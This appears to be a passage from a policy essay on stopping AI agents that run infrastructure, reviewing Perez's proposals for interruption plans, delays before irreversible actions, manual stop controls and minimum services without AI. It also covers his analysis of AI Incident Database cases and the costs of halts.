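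The survey understates how much law applies to physical services, because Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. It therefore omits California's rules for driverless cars and the Texas rule on data centres, although both are far more specific than Article 14. Aviation law also covers a stop from start to finish. When the American authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air land first. They later listed the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

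Sector rules work less well when agents from several industries depend on one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, helps to identify who could act. It distinguishes three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can act on any of them.
- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so none can control all the agents alone.
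- Agents meet on public infrastructure such as the open internet, with no central authority.

The framework covers agents based on language models, but the distinction is useful for other agents too. A retailer can pause all its own ordering agents. Companies connected to a power grid share rules that can require their equipment to stay on or disconnect gradually. If thousands of firms' agents book lorries from one another over the internet, there may be nobody who can pause them all at once. Reid and colleagues aim to show policymakers such gaps but make no policy recommendations.

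Perez proposes requiring companies that share an AI system to agree on a plan for interrupting it before they put it into use. In an emergency, a public agency could order computing companies and other intermediaries to stop specified agent activity. Each order would state the conditions for resuming and would expire after a short time unless renewed.

An agreed plan would help most if people practised it, as airlines do by following Eurocontrol's take-off times every day. An agency that had never used its emergency power would have to find the right companies, explain the order and check the results while the agents kept working. It would also need advice from the grid or transport operators, because a computing company can't tell which of its customers' agents are keeping a pump running.

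### How often anyone stops harmful AI

Perez studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

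Stops in the other 241 cases came mainly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

The 80% figure counts a car crash as an incident without a stop even if it happened too fast for anyone to intervene, so it does not measure how often stop buttons fail. The database also contains many deepfakes and other information harms, which have little in common with a runaway pump.

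Successful stops are also less likely to make the news. Let *p* be the true share of dangerous events that someone stops, *a* the chance that a stopped event enters the database, and *b* the chance that an unstopped one does. The share of stops in the database is then

*pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

If people stopped 80% of dangerous events, but the database included only 5% of the stopped events and 80% of the rest, it would show stops in 20% of cases. These reporting rates are invented to illustrate that Perez's result is compatible with very different success rates.

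Perez's findings on what was missing are more useful for infrastructure. Of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but absent, he concluded that 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. The pattern reversed for physical harms, with 13 legal gaps and 51 technical ones. Among systems that acted with little supervision, there were 5 legal gaps and 30 technical ones. Half of those technical gaps involved vehicles, and giving an official the power to stop a vehicle achieves little if it has no safe way to stop.

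These classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements partly by hand and partly by fixed rules. He also checked 24 of the harder cases in which the models had agreed, and changed five. His rules classed harms from AI-made content on platforms as legal gaps, which raised the number of legal gaps. The reversal for physical harms does not depend on that rule, but it is based on only 64 cases, including 18 technical gaps that involved chatbots and similar systems.

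### Delays before irreversible actions

Because some stops will fail or come too late, Perez wants to limit in advance the damage an agent can do. For certain actions, the law could require a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, much as computer systems hold output until they no longer need to roll back. For example, a bank might hold a transfer so that someone could cancel it.

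A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a fraction *p* of actions are harmful, people catch a fraction *s* of those during the delay, each would cause harm *H*, and delaying any action costs *k*. The delay pays for itself when

*psH > k*

If one order in 1,000 is badly wrong, each bad order would cost £20,000, and staff catch half of them, the delay saves an average of £10 per order. It would be worth imposing if waiting cost £2 per order. But if agents place 10,000 orders a day and staff can check only 500, chosen at random, they catch 5% of the bad ones. The saving falls to £1 per order, which is less than the cost of waiting. To make the delay worthwhile, a company would have to direct its staff to the riskiest orders.

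Delays also change how agents affect one another. In the earlier example of a retailer's orders, holding every order for a week would lengthen the lead time from four weeks to five and raise the minimum variance of orders from 3.88 to 5 times that of sales. A hold meant to prevent bad orders would make ordinary swings in orders larger. Holding only unusually large orders would cause less trouble.

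After a large loss of generation, load shedding may have to begin in about a second, so even a two-second check would take too long. Perez therefore allows exceptions where delay would be dangerous, but someone has to identify them beforehand. A fixed list of urgent commands would not always be right, because closing a gas valve may prevent an explosion on one day and cut off a power plant on another.

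### Manual controls and services without AI

Perez would also require agent-controlled equipment to have a clearly marked manual control. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. His example is a connected oven that overheats while only a child is at home. The control would work even if the agent, the network and the owner's account all failed.

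An oven's control could cut off the heat, but one for a chemical plant or a train would have to start a prepared sequence or alert a trained person. A button that disconnected a power plant immediately could make a voltage problem worse. Manual controls are also open to misuse. One British train company recorded 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018. If a frightening news report led thousands of people to switch off home batteries or car chargers at once, the grid would undergo a sudden change like the one in Virginia. Staggering the disconnections would reduce that danger but make the button slower to work in a real fire.

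Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have a duty to maintain a minimum service while their AI is interrupted, though it would not have to match their normal performance. For example, a hospital would need to be able to assess urgent patients, and a water company would need to keep water flowing.

The minimum water supply has to last as long as the interruption. Suppose a town needs at least 4 million litres a day, staff can supply 3 million without AI, and storage tanks hold another 6 million. The tanks cover the shortfall for six days. If repairing the agents might take two weeks, the town needs more storage, more trained staff or another source. Stopping the agents also won't restore the supply if they have already damaged the plant. Countries that rely heavily on desalination have little to fall back on, as Israel found in September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of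 its desalination capacity.

Staff can run the service manually only if they keep practising. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them, so a water company that keeps two employees in front of a screen may not have a working fallback. Regular periods of manual operation would test the fallback better, though work would be slower and staff would make some errors.

### The cost of stopping and of being ready to stop

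Fallbacks are expensive, and some are not worth the cost. For NATS, reducing air traffic made more sense than paying for enough staff to replace its automatic flight-plan processing. A hospital can't reduce emergencies in the same way, which supports Perez's view that each sector should set its own minimum.

Competition also discourages precautions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose less careful ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. In infrastructure, much of the harm falls on people who never chose the agent, so a voluntary certificate probably wouldn't be enough. Requiring all suppliers to include the checks would remove the advantage of skipping them, but it could make customers pay for delays that do little good.

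Long halts can do lasting economic damage even when they are physically safe. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the American government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. One analysis that Perez cites put the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs, although it is difficult to separate the effects of the halt from those of the disaster.

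A halt limited to equipment with the same fault would cause less disruption, but officials would need to know which agents shared the faulty model and which services depended on them. Without that information, they would have to choose between stopping too many agents and stopping too few while the investigation continued.
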